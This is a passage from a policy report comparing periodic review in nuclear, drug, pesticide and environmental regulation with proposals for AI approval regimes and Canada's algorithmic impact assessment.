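The NRC can still impose large improvements, but it took an accident to prompt its 1981 fire rules. Six years earlier, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant had shown that one event could disable several safety systems.

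Before the experts' visit in 2010, NRC staff compared their programme with the IAEA's fourteen factors and found no significant gaps. The comparison was limited because the staff couldn't readily get foreign operators' reviews and relied mostly on regulators' assessments of them. The staff also acknowledged that the agency had not historically reviewed international standards and practices. American plants, they noted, did not have to update their estimates of the probability of a severe accident, so an old estimate may no longer describe a plant that has since changed.

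The visiting team suggested that the NRC learn from other countries' reviews. The agency hired Argonne National Laboratory, where Chopra and colleagues studied fourteen documents from nine countries. They found several problems that the main US guidance on ageing did not mention. At Olkiluoto in Finland, a steam valve had failed because the magnet holding it open weakened over time, and seals on some emergency diesel generators had become brittle. At Kori in South Korea, reviewers wanted a long-term plan to monitor radiation damage to coatings inside the containment building.

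These findings were useful, and they suggest that a written review of the whole plant helps people elsewhere, who can read it without following ten years of inspection reports. They don't prove that periodic reviews find faults that American inspectors would miss. Plants use different parts, and ordinary maintenance may have revealed the failed valve long before anyone wrote the review. The documents also rarely gave enough detail to judge how serious a problem was.

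The IAEA accepts that continuous oversight can achieve the same results as periodic review if it is broad and rigorous enough. Continuous oversight also lets operators make improvements steadily and avoid a large programme of work every ten years. The American approach therefore depends on thorough day-to-day oversight. Licence renewal can't make up for much if that oversight weakens, because renewal deals mainly with ageing. The operator has to show how it will look after long-lived parts such as the reactor vessel, cables and buried pipes, and the NRC supplements the environmental impact statement.

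According to Joule Post's *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses After 16 Won Approval* (2026), 25 US reactors had licences to run for 80 years by late 2026. The NRC had approved 16 of these in the 18 months to June. The original 40-year limit came from economic and antitrust law, not from a judgement about how long a reactor lasts, so running past 40 years isn't alarming in itself.

The intervals may soon grow, however, because in July 2026 NRC (2026) proposed longer renewal terms as part of a large revision of its rules. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reports that terms would rise from 20 years to 40, with the final rule expected in December. NRC staff have separately asked for permission to make inspections more efficient and focus them on the matters most important to safety. That may well be sensible, but in 2010 the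 agency defended its system largely by counting inspection hours, and this defence gets weaker if the hours fall while the time between renewals doubles.

### What a drug trial can detect

Drug regulators can ask a company to give its drug to several hundred volunteers and count the results. Nuclear regulators can't ask for an equivalent experiment, because nobody can run several hundred reactors to destruction to see how often they fail.

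In the United States, a drug company first sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal data and a plan for testing the drug in people. These human trials usually have three phases. In Phase 1, researchers look for a tolerable dose in perhaps 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. In Phase 2, they get a first idea of whether the drug works by testing it in up to several hundred patients. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in several hundred to 3,000 patients. To approve the drug, the FDA must find substantial evidence that it works and conclude that its benefits outweigh its risks.

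The number of people in a trial limits which harms it can reveal. If a drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of the people who take it, the chance that none of n people taking it will be affected is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 5 per cent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of including no cases.

Under the statistical "rule of three", if none of n people shows a particular harm, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate is about 3 divided by n. With no cases among 3,000 people, the rate may still be about 1 in 1,000. If two million people then took the drug, that rate would mean about 2,000 cases of liver failure.

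Earlier phases are smaller, so they can rule out only more common harms. If no cases of a harm appear in a phase 1 trial of 50 people, it could still affect up to 6 per cent of users. In a phase 2 trial of 300, the limit is 1 per cent. Only people who took the drug count towards n, so if half of the 3,000 people in a phase 3 trial received a placebo, n is 1,500 and the limit rises to 1 in 500.

The rule also assumes that doctors would recognise a case caused by the drug. Liver failure in a healthy young adult stands out, but a heart attack in an older patient may not. If 1 per cent of patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway and the drug raises this to 1.1 per cent, a trial with 1,500 people in each group would have about 15 heart attacks on the placebo and 16 or 17 on the drug. A difference that small often arises by chance, so the trial would almost certainly miss the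 harm, even though the drug would be causing one extra heart attack per 1,000 patients.

Trials are also limited by their length. Under guidelines that American, European and Japanese regulators agreed in the 1990s, at least 100 patients should take a medicine intended for long-term use for a year before it is approved. If none of them suffers a particular harm, the true rate over that year could still be as high as 3 per cent, by the rule of three. A one-year trial also cannot detect harms that take five years to appear.

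### After a drug is approved

Trial volunteers also tend to be healthier and more alike than the patients who eventually take the drug. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, remark that some might think of the real trial as starting after approval. The FDA's traditional system was poorly suited to running such a trial. It relied on busy doctors to suspect that a drug had caused a patient's problem, doubt a treatment they had chosen, and send in a report. The system could provide little information about how well drugs worked in ordinary use or about "off-label" prescribing, in which doctors use a drug for a purpose that the regulator never assessed.

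In 2006, after heavy publicity about side effects of the painkiller Vioxx, the Institute of Medicine proposed a stronger drug safety system. Its main element was a review of everything known about each new drug after five years on the market. The FDA's safety office would share authority with the office that had approved the drug. This matters because officials who approved a drug may find it hard to conclude that they were wrong.

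Congress stopped short of that in 2007, but it gave the FDA wider power to require studies after approval and told it to analyse side-effect reports 18 months after approval or once 10,000 people had used the drug, whichever came later. It removed that fixed timing in 2016. Companies must still send the FDA periodic safety reports, normally every three months for the first three years and yearly after that. The standard European schedule starts with a report every six months and lengthens to one every three years, which makes sense if surprises become less likely as more people take the drug.

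The FDA can also approve a drug early, on indirect evidence that it probably works, on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until April 2023, and doctors could keep prescribing the drug in the meantime.

*Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes a more thorough version, called adaptive licensing. The regulator approves a drug earlier, but conditionally and only for patients whose likely benefit justifies the risk. It then follows those patients through registries and electronic health records, and changes the licence as evidence comes in. Traditional licensing leaves most people who take a new drug unobserved, whereas adaptive licensing accepts more uncertainty at the start and tries to learn from nearly all of them.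 This is worthwhile only if the monitoring happens, and the FDA's older reporting system is a reason to worry that it may not.

### Pesticides and the late review

American pesticide law, unlike drug law, requires review on a fixed cycle. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers a pesticide if it expects no "unreasonable adverse effects", weighing the risks against the benefits of use. It must then review each registered pesticide every 15 years. The agency publishes a work plan, requires the manufacturer to supply any missing studies, drafts a new risk assessment, takes comments and decides whether the product still meets the standard. It can change the label, restrict some uses or cancel the registration.

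The EPA's first round of reviews for older pesticides was due by October 2022. It covered more than 700 cases, each consisting of one active ingredient or several related ones. By then the EPA had reached some kind of decision on most of them, but many were "interim", meaning the agency still had other work to finish, often on endangered species. In December 2022, Congress moved the deadline to October 2026.

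The extension changed little for manufacturers, because an American registration doesn't lapse when the EPA misses the deadline. The product stays on sale under the old terms. A manufacturer that expects new restrictions therefore has little reason to hurry, and an overstretched agency can fall behind without visible consequences.

The European Union tries to solve this with approvals that expire. Under its 2009 regulation, a new active substance is normally approved for up to ten years and renewed for up to fifteen. Substances that regulators would like farmers to replace are approved for no more than seven. The manufacturer has to apply for renewal three years before the end date and supply updated evidence, or the approval runs out.

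In principle, this makes the company bear the consequences of delay. However, if the review is late for reasons beyond the applicant's control, the European Commission extends the approval until the authorities can decide. This avoids unfairly banning a product because officials were slow, but it also means that products stay on the market during a slow review, much as they do in the United States.

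Both systems have struggled with the weedkiller glyphosate. The EU renewed its approval for five years in 2017, extended that by a year because the new assessment wasn't ready, and in 2023 renewed it for another ten. The EPA issued an interim decision in 2020. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the part on human health, and the agency withdrew the rest. Farmers in both places could use the product throughout. The European expiry date did at least force a public decision, though a deadline may not achieve more than that when the regulator can extend it.

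### How often do rules learn?

The three regimes review products. McCray and colleagues looked at whether US agencies also review their own rules. They searched for examples of "planned adaptation", meaning programmes that commit in advance to re-examining a policy from scratch and make a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review.

They collected 32 initiatives that were supposed to involve revising rules. Nineteen belonged to individual agencies working on health, safety or the environment, four to agencies in other fields, and nine applied across the government. More than half failed the first check, which was whether the initiative had happened and changed anything of substance. Six were announcements that an agency would review its rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of these cycles took place. In another case, the White House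 budget office asked the public to name rules that needed adjusting. People named 71, and the office ordered agencies to defend 23 of them in writing, but it had apparently dropped the exercise by 2004.

Other programmes did only half of what planned adaptation requires. Some agencies changed or deleted rules without finding out what effects they had had. The highway safety agency published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which a study had led to a change.

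Five of the 32 programmes were left, covering air pollutants, aviation safety, drugs, human nutrition and animal nutrition. This count is not a success rate, because the researchers found their cases by asking around and could easily have missed some. The 32 do not include nuclear licensing or pesticide re-review. Still, the researchers were looking for successes, and they found very few for a government as large as that of the United States.

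The air pollution programme was the most developed. The law requires a scientific review of each standard every five years. EPA researchers summarise the evidence and outside scientists check the summary before policy officials consider a change. The agency has often been late, and some reviews began only after a lawsuit. But the programme has changed how people understand the problem. Early rules on particles dealt with visible smoke. Later reviews moved the standard to particles under 10 micrometres across, then under 2.5, as evidence grew that the small ones did most of the harm. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews.

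That research illustrates the best argument for scheduled review, which is that a set date gives the regulator, the industry and its critics a reason to have evidence ready. If everyone regards a decision as permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for studies of whether it was right.

In aviation, reviews follow accidents rather than a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress separated the board from the transport department in 1975, after cargo doors on DC-10 aircraft had failed in flight and critics had accused the authorities of resisting the board's advice. The board has since made more than 10,000 recommendations on all kinds of transport, and the responsible bodies have carried out over 80 per cent of them. All five programmes separate the people who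 assess the evidence from those who decide what to do about it.

Planned adaptation is rare because agencies have small budgets for writing rules and dislike appearing to change their minds. Rules that everyone expects to change are also hard to enforce. Neither companies nor campaigners push for reviews, even though both often think that a rule is wrong. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies prefer a bad rule they can plan around to a better one that keeps changing, while campaigners fear losing what they have won each time a rule is reconsidered. Where planned adaptation exists, it generally came from outside the agency, often from Congress.

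### An "FDA for AI"?

People who want stronger control of AI often propose an approval regime modelled on these agencies, usually called an "FDA for AI". *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scored US agencies on five features that an AI regulator might need, such as expertise and willingness to fine powerful companies. The EPA came first, and the NRC and the FDA were both in the top 5 per cent. The researchers stress that the scores indicate which agencies deserve study, not how well they work. Some of the measures are also crude. The FDA came at the bottom for assessing uncertainty because the score counted certain terms in its regulations, although it deals with uncertainty every day when it judges clinical trials.

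In *New rules?*, a study for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Smakman (2024) argue for borrowing from drug regulation.

They draw on British regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions to argue that voluntary industry schemes can't replace a public regulator with real powers, and that companies shouldn't design the tests they have to pass. They also want monitoring after release, because an AI system's behaviour can change with new data and good results in one setting may not carry over to another. They concede that these sectors are imperfect comparisons for AI, and that some of them have monitored products badly.

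Perhaps the best reason to copy the FDA is that requiring approval gives companies a reason to produce evidence. Drug companies pay for large trials because they can't sell the drug without them. If an AI developer may release a model unless somebody proves it dangerous, the developer benefits from a lack of evidence. If the developer needs approval first, missing evidence delays the release, so the developer has a reason to produce it.

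Drug-style testing is hard to apply to general-purpose AI models because drugs are unusually easy to test. A drug is a fixed substance, and the company seeks approval to use it at a stated dose for a stated disease. A general-purpose model has no such specific use, so nearly all of its use is what drug regulators would call off-label, which is where the FDA's monitoring was weakest. Developers also update models often and connect them to new tools. The FDA lets makers of medical software get approval in advance for planned changes, but it is harder to describe every change in advance for a general-purpose system.

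The statistics used in drug trials also transfer badly to AI. The rule of three works if the people in the trial resemble the people who will take the drug. Unlike people taking a drug, some users of an AI model search hard for ways to make it fail, and once one person finds a request that gets past its safeguards, thousands can copy it. Three thousand harmless answers in a test are therefore weak evidence about what those users will get.

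A regulator that steps in only when an AI model is about to be sold may be too late for some of the most serious risks. Before approval, a new drug can harm only the volunteers in its trials, but an AI company can use a powerful model internally, or have it stolen, before it seeks permission to sell it. Nuclear licensing fits AI better in this respect, because the first permission comes before construction and inspectors stay on the site. However, AI developers have no theory that lets them predict their models' behaviour in the way that nuclear engineers can calculate how a reactor will respond to a broken pipe.

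An approval regime for AI is still possible, but it should probably copy the parts of these systems that don't depend on a fixed product. Adaptive licensing looks the most promising. A developer could release a model to a limited group, watch how they use it and widen access as the evidence improves. In one respect this should be easier than with drugs, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of its use, while a drug company rarely sees its patients. The regulator could also order the company to restrict the model or switch it off. If the developer has published the model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can observe most of the use, and withdrawing approval won't remove the copies.

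## How accurate have assessments been, and do they change decisions?

After a project opens, agencies seldom check whether the forecasts in its environmental impact statement came true. Researchers have occasionally checked, and their results seem contradictory at first.

### Checking old forecasts

In an American audit published in 1987, a researcher compared 239 forecasts from a representative set of 29 impact statements with what later happened. Few forecasts were plainly wrong, and unanticipated impacts were even rarer. But only 30 per cent of the impacts were clearly close to the forecast. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because the forecast was vague enough to fit a wide range of outcomes.

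Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, tried to check 865 predictions from 28 British projects through site visits, interviews and document searches. They could test 488 (56 per cent) and judged 79 per cent of those accurate or nearly so, which is 44 per cent of all the predictions. They could not test the other 377, usually because there was no data, the prediction was ambiguous or it depended on timing. Many of these untested predictions may also have been right.

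A 1991 Australian audit also reported 44 per cent, but the two figures measure different things and match only by coincidence. The auditor took only important predictions that contained a testable number and measured how close each one came to the actual impact. Their average accuracy was 44 per cent, with a standard error of 5 points. Predictions were less accurate when the impact turned out worse than forecast, averaging 33 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the rest. These averages imply that a little under half of the impacts were worse than forecast, so the errors went in both directions.

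An assessment's measured accuracy can depend as much on the scoring method as on the quality of the forecasts. Suppose assessors predict that a quarry will send 100 lorries a day through a village, and 200 come. If an auditor divides the smaller number by the larger, the forecast scores 50 per cent. If the assessors had written only that traffic would increase, an auditor who marked predictions right or wrong would have had to mark that one right. Assessors who want a good record or want to avoid a lawsuit therefore have a reason to be vague. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, says assessors also tend to leave out how uncertain they are, partly to look confident and avoid challenge.

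Although their percentages differ, the audits agree that assessors usually listed the right kinds of impact but were much worse at predicting their size, and often wrote predictions that nobody could test. Wood and colleagues found only six impacts that the assessors had missed altogether, but there may have been more, because people tend to monitor the effects they already expect. The projects were also mostly of familiar kinds, such as quarries, where assessors could learn from many earlier examples. They would have less to draw on for a technology with no predecessors.

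### Dirty water at clean mines

Vagueness is less of a problem in water pollution, where legal standards are numerical limits that a laboratory can test against. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) examined 25 large American mines that produced metals such as gold and copper. The impact statements often contained two forecasts for each mine, one of what mining might do to the water without remedies and one that assumed remedies such as liners and water treatment.

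| | Surface water | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Mines where mining pushed pollution above standards, out of 25 | 15 | 13 |
| Of these, mines with a forecast of low impact without remedies | 4 | 2 |
| Of these, mines with a forecast of low impact with remedies | 11 | 10 |

Mining pushed pollution above the standards at 19 of the 25 mines. The assessors had often recognised the danger but trusted the remedies too much. Remedies failed at 16 mines, and at nine of these a liner leaked, an embankment failed or mine waste spilled. Assessors had also misjudged the chemistry of the rock at 11 mines and the movement of water at six. Nine mines developed acid drainage, which forms when air and water react with sulphide minerals in broken rock. For eight of them, an earlier statement had rated the risk as low or given no information about it.

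A much simpler forecast might have been more accurate. Thirteen of the mines were close to streams or discharged into them, and had rock that was fairly likely to release acid or other contaminants. Pollution exceeded surface water standards at 11 of these mines, although the statements for ten of them had forecast that it wouldn't. Assessors could have checked both conditions before mining began, but the researchers found the pattern after the outcomes were known, so it would need to be tested on other mines.

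Kuipers and colleagues point to a reason for the optimistic forecasts. With a few exceptions, a regulator could not approve a mine unless its impact statement forecast acceptable water quality after remedies, and nearly every statement did. Substantive duties have this weakness because a standard that a project must meet on paper gives everyone who wants the project a reason to forecast compliance. The standard protects the water only if someone measures the pollution afterwards and has the power to act on the result.

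The campaign group Earthworks paid for the publication. The researchers chose mines partly because data were available, and mines with pollution problems tend to have more data. They tried to include clean mines as well, but the share of mines that broke the standards may still be too high for the industry as a whole. The liner and embankment failures are harder to dismiss, because they happened whether or not the mines were typical.

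Forecasts of benefits can also be too optimistic. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) examined three coal mines in endangered caribou habitat in British Columbia. The mines delivered 59 per cent of the jobs and 34 per cent of the corporate tax revenue forecast in their assessments. Three mines are too few to give a general rate. But an audit of the environmental predictions alone would have missed these errors, which matter because the forecast benefits were part of the case for accepting harm to the caribou.

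### Harms found after drug approval

Drug companies can run far better experiments before approval than mining companies can, but they still miss harms. PCOM Library's *Hot Topics* reprints the summary of a 2017 study by Downing and colleagues, who followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32 per cent) had a serious new safety problem, meaning that the drug left the market for safety reasons, the FDA added a boxed warning (its most prominent kind) or the agency issued a public safety communication. The median time from approval to the first of these events was 4.2 years, so more than half of the affected drugs had their first problem before the five-year review that the Institute of Medicine had proposed.

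The Hospitalist, reporting on the same study, notes that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Safety problems were also more common among drugs that the FDA had approved close to its decision deadline. Officials may have rushed these reviews, or difficult drugs may both take longer to review and cause more problems later. Either way, the finding is a reason for caution about using deadlines to speed up assessments.

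*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a more recent paper, reports that 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs that received early approval from 2011 to 2020 (69 per cent) later had some kind of safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. This much higher rate includes drugs that only had ordinary additions to the warnings on their labels, which Downing and colleagues left out. Under their narrower definition, at most 12 of the 52 drugs (23 per cent) would qualify. As with the environmental audits, much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to count.

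A later warning also doesn't show that approval was a mistake. The FDA approves drugs knowing that trials will miss some harms, and a new warning means somebody found one. A regulator that monitored drugs badly would record fewer safety events even though more patients were injured. Environmental agencies can also look accurate if nobody measures the outcomes they forecast, because their errors go unnoticed. Kuipers and colleagues needed about 16 months just to collect the impact statements for their study, and found that no single archive held them all.

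### Do agencies change their plans?

An inaccurate forecast can still be useful if writing it leads people to reconsider the project. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava and Thogmartin, 2025) looked for changes made during the assessment process in 108 American impact statements. Agencies changed the alternatives under study in 78 of them, and credited public comments in 69 of those cases. In 45 statements, they changed their mitigation plans in response to comments. They changed their preferred alternative in only 21 of the 104 statements where the researchers could check this, and credited the public in all 21.

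These numbers are better evidence that agencies make changes than that comments cause them. Agencies like to show that they listened, and may credit the public for changes their own staff already wanted. Still, assessment does seem to change how an agency carries out a project more often than it changes which option the agency prefers. The benefit depends on whether the changes work, and many of the remedies promised at the mines did not.

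The predicted damage can also fall during the process. In *Evidence-Based Recommendations for Improving National Environmental Policy Act Implementation*, Ruple, Pleune and Heiny cite a study of oil and gas projects in the Mountain West that found lower predicted impacts in the final statements than in the drafts. Showing that the process had helped the environment would also require measuring what happened after drilling began.

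Few projects seem to be abandoned outright. Kuipers and colleagues identified 137 major mines subject to NEPA, and companies withdrew four or five of them after the environmental review. The researchers didn't establish why. A company may withdraw because the review revealed a serious problem or because the price of gold has fallen.

It is even harder to count the projects where an agency had already made up its mind and wrote the statement to justify the decision. If a statement leads to no changes, the original plan may have been sound, or nobody may have been willing to change it. Assessments from seven countries are similarly ambiguous. The assessors described few impacts as significant, perhaps because developers had already removed the worst harms from their designs. But the assessors relied mostly on professional judgement, with little explanation, and often called remedies effective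 without saying why.

### The price in time and money

According to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the median American impact statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years from the notice of intent, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Agencies finished 41 per cent of the 2024 statements within the two-year limit, although many had begun before Congress set it. Of the 1,903 statements that agencies completed from 2010 to 2024, 15 took between 13 and 14 years. These durations include any periods when work had stopped, and the council did not try to identify what caused the delays.

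Statements are also long. The Council on Environmental Quality (2020) found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) compared statements for energy projects from before and after Congress imposed page limits in 2023. The median fell from 260 pages to 212, but 35 per cent of the later statements still exceeded 300 pages, the limit for even the most complex projects. These figures are much lower than the council's partly because Zapatka and Landau counted every 500 words of main text as a page and left out appendices. They did not examine whether the shorter statements were better or worse, or whether agencies had moved material into the appendices.

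Most projects avoid this burden, since 91 per cent of the roughly 32,000 energy reviews in the same data were categorical exclusions. For the others, Zapatka and Landau see promise in tiering, the mix of broad and narrower statements that the court had suggested for the breeder programme. Among low-carbon energy projects, the narrower statements took a median of 593 days, against 1,087 for ordinary ones, though the sample was small. The 593 days also exclude the time spent on the broad statement, so an agency would probably save time overall only if it reused that statement for several projects.

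Approval regimes can cost much more. Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*, report that the reactor company NuScale spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour applying for certification of a small reactor design. This was the company's own spending, not the regulator's fee, and it presumably includes engineering that any reactor NuScale hoped to sell would have needed. NuScale also changed the design during the NRC's review, for example by redesigning valves in the emergency cooling system, so both sides had to repeat work. When the NRC certified the design in January 2023, NuScale was already seeking approval for a more powerful version.

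No comparable figure exists for the benefits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked into the costs and benefits of NEPA reviews in 2014 and found very little information on either. Defenders of the reviews therefore have to argue from damage that didn't happen, while critics can cite costs and delays.

### What else causes delay?

Defenders of NEPA reply that critics blame the law for delays it didn't cause. Ruple and colleagues studied more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions made between 2004 and 2020. Environmental impact statements usually took longer than environmental assessments, which usually took longer than categorical exclusions. But the level of review, the type of activity, the region and the starting year together explained only 25 per cent of the variation in how long decisions took. A surprising number of exclusions took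 longer than the median environmental assessment. The other causes of delay the researchers found were tight budgets, staff turnover, applicants who were slow to send information and the demands of other laws.

They also mention a rare natural experiment. Only some of the government's critical habitat designations for endangered species have gone through NEPA review, and those took 93 days less on average than the rest. An extra review is unlikely to have made the work faster, so the offices doing the reviews may have differed in other ways. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that NEPA always slows an agency down.

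The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, makes the same case in *Permitting Reform and the Incidence of NEPA as a Source of “Delays”*, based on a review of more than 40 documents. The paper cites a survey in which federal agencies attributed delay to factors outside the NEPA process 68 to 84 per cent of the time, and a study that found Forest Service environmental reviews take up about a fifth of a project's total planned implementation time.

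This reply is persuasive about the paperwork but weaker on the full burden of the duty. Staff shortages may be a budget problem, but agencies need many of those staff because the law requires the studies. Lawsuits add to the burden. Of the major transport and energy projects that needed a full statement and completed their reviews between 2010 and 2018, 28 per cent faced lawsuits before construction, and 89 per cent of those cases included a NEPA claim. Nearly two-thirds of the solar projects ended up in court. Ruple and colleagues themselves found that fear of litigation makes agencies slower and their documents longer, so a lawsuit against one project can lengthen the statements for many others.

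Defenders also argue that assessment does the most good before anyone files a document. A developer who knows that a study is coming may choose a less sensitive site or abandon a bad idea early, and the eventual statement will then seem to have changed nothing. This is plausible, because plans are easiest to change at that stage, but there is little direct evidence for it. An audit of finished statements can't measure the effect, since the discarded plans never appear in them. Such audits also miss any harm done by the prospect of review, such as a useful solar farm that nobody proposed because the process looked too slow. To learn which effect is larger, researchers would need to see developers' early plans or interview the people who made them.

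## What happened when assessments were required for automated decision systems?

Environmental assessment already had this mixed record in April 2018, when the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed adapting it for automated decision systems. These are programs that make decisions about people or help officials make them, such as by scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending. In the proposal, Reisman and colleagues complained that few American agencies had to disclose which systems they used. In New Orleans, the data company Palantir had given the police its software for free, so the city council was less likely to notice it than an ordinary purchase. After journalists revealed the arrangement, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

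Under the proposal, an agency would first publish its own definition of an automated decision system, broad enough to cover a program that rates teachers but not a spell-checker. It would then list its systems, assess how each might affect different communities, plan how outside researchers could examine the systems, and take public comments, all before committing to a new system. It would repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years, whereas NEPA has no periodic review. The proposal also went beyond NEPA's procedural duty by letting people try to stop a system that failed to benefit the communities it affected.

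### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government introduced its own version within a year. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020. It covers software that makes or supports decisions about people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to pay a benefit or let a visitor into the country. The directive is an internal government policy, so it doesn't bind private companies.

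A department completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment when it starts designing a system and again before launch, when it must publish the result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current guide from the government's central management office, describes 65 questions about risk. The answers add up to a maximum of 169 points:

| Area | What the questions cover | Maximum points |
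|---|---|---|
| Project | Whether the programme serves disadvantaged groups, and whether fraudsters might target the system | 22 |
| System | What it does, who built it and who is accountable for it | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it is secret, hard to explain or still learning | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision, such as a benefit or a permit | 8 |
| Impact | How severe, lasting and reversible the effects could be | 52 |
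| Data | Whether the data is personal, how sensitive it is and where it comes from | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consulting people, testing the data for bias and letting people challenge decisions. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of these points, the tool takes 15 per cent off the risk score; otherwise the score stays the same. The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the system in one of four impact levels.

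Each level brings its own duties. In the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the main ones were:

| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide | None |
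| III: high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | The department's top official |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

For systems at Level II and above, the department also had to analyse how the system might affect different groups and explain the decision to anyone it refused a benefit. The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed, among other changes, that a senior official approve even Level I systems and that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where staff overruled the software.

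Canadian departments must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Each department chooses the interval, but the guide suggests shorter ones for systems at Levels III and IV and for those that affect many people.

### An invented system

Suppose a department wants software that pays most wildfire relief claims automatically and holds back any that look fraudulent. The questions in this example come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), but the scores are invented.

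The programme could attract fraud and serves people who have lost their homes, so the project scores 12 points. An outside company built the software, which adds 6. The company keeps the algorithm secret and can't easily explain its results, which adds 9. The decisions concern economic interests and social assistance, which adds 2. A family could wait months for money if the software wrongly held back its claim, so the impact section adds 28. The software combines personal information from tax, insurance and property records, which adds 33. The total is 90 points, or 53 per cent, which is Level III. At that level, a human would have to make the final decision on every claim, which would defeat much of the software's purpose.

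The department then adds up its mitigation points. If it has 61 out of 77, just under 80 per cent, the level stays the same. With one more point, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system drops to Level II, where the software is allowed to decide claims by itself. In an older version of the questionnaire, a department could earn a point by logging the times staff overruled the system, which is sensible but a poor substitute for having someone read the claims.

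The guide also tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it gives departments a lower risk score for knowing less. If nobody has found out how long the harm from a wrong decision would last, the department records it as brief. However, departments can answer "unsure" to some questions in the 2025 list, and are asked to explain why.

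If the department later used the software for flood claims, it would need a new assessment, because the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires one after any significant modification.

### How departments used it

Employment and Social Development Canada has to recalculate about 300,000 unemployment insurance claims a year after new information comes in. It trained a model to predict whether each recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that it could close the unchanged claims without an officer working through them. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives this system a low score of 30 points and puts it in Level I, which requires no outside review.

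Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data. The likely effects on claimants' rights, dignity, health and finances scored one point each, for "little to no impact". The department justified several of these ratings with the same paragraph about clearing its backlog. It acknowledged that the model could wrongly close the claim of someone who was owed more money. Staff check a random sample of the closed claims, and an officer recalculates a claim if the claimant asks, but people who don't know they have been underpaid have little reason to ask. Level I may still have been the right rating, but the department wasn't required to have an outside expert check it.

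*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) reports a similar weakness in the assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. Many of the questions were subjective and allowed only a yes or no, and the answers gave little information about why the system might cause harm. The 2025 revision partly addressed this with more detailed questions and more room for explanations.

The larger problem was that few assessments appeared. In February 2021, *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (Borthwick, 2021) reported that departments had submitted only one and that the defence department had skipped its own. By August 2024 there were 22, according to *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024). Nearly half came from the immigration department. Kaye's *AI Governance on the Ground* adds that IT staff had often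 run the early ones.

It is hard to say how many assessments there should have been, because many government systems make no decisions about people and so don't need one. The Government of Canada published its first register of AI systems in November 2025. Officials compiled it partly from freedom-of-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*. This suggests that the government had no complete list of its own systems six years after the directive took effect.

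The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed to "increase and verify" compliance by having a senior official in each department sign a report confirming that the department had followed the rules. Until then, the Secretariat seems to have relied largely on departments to check their own compliance. But it has reviewed the directive four times since 2020 and changed the questionnaire along the way. McCray and colleagues found few American agencies that did as much to review and update their own rules.

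### Duties in Europe and the United States

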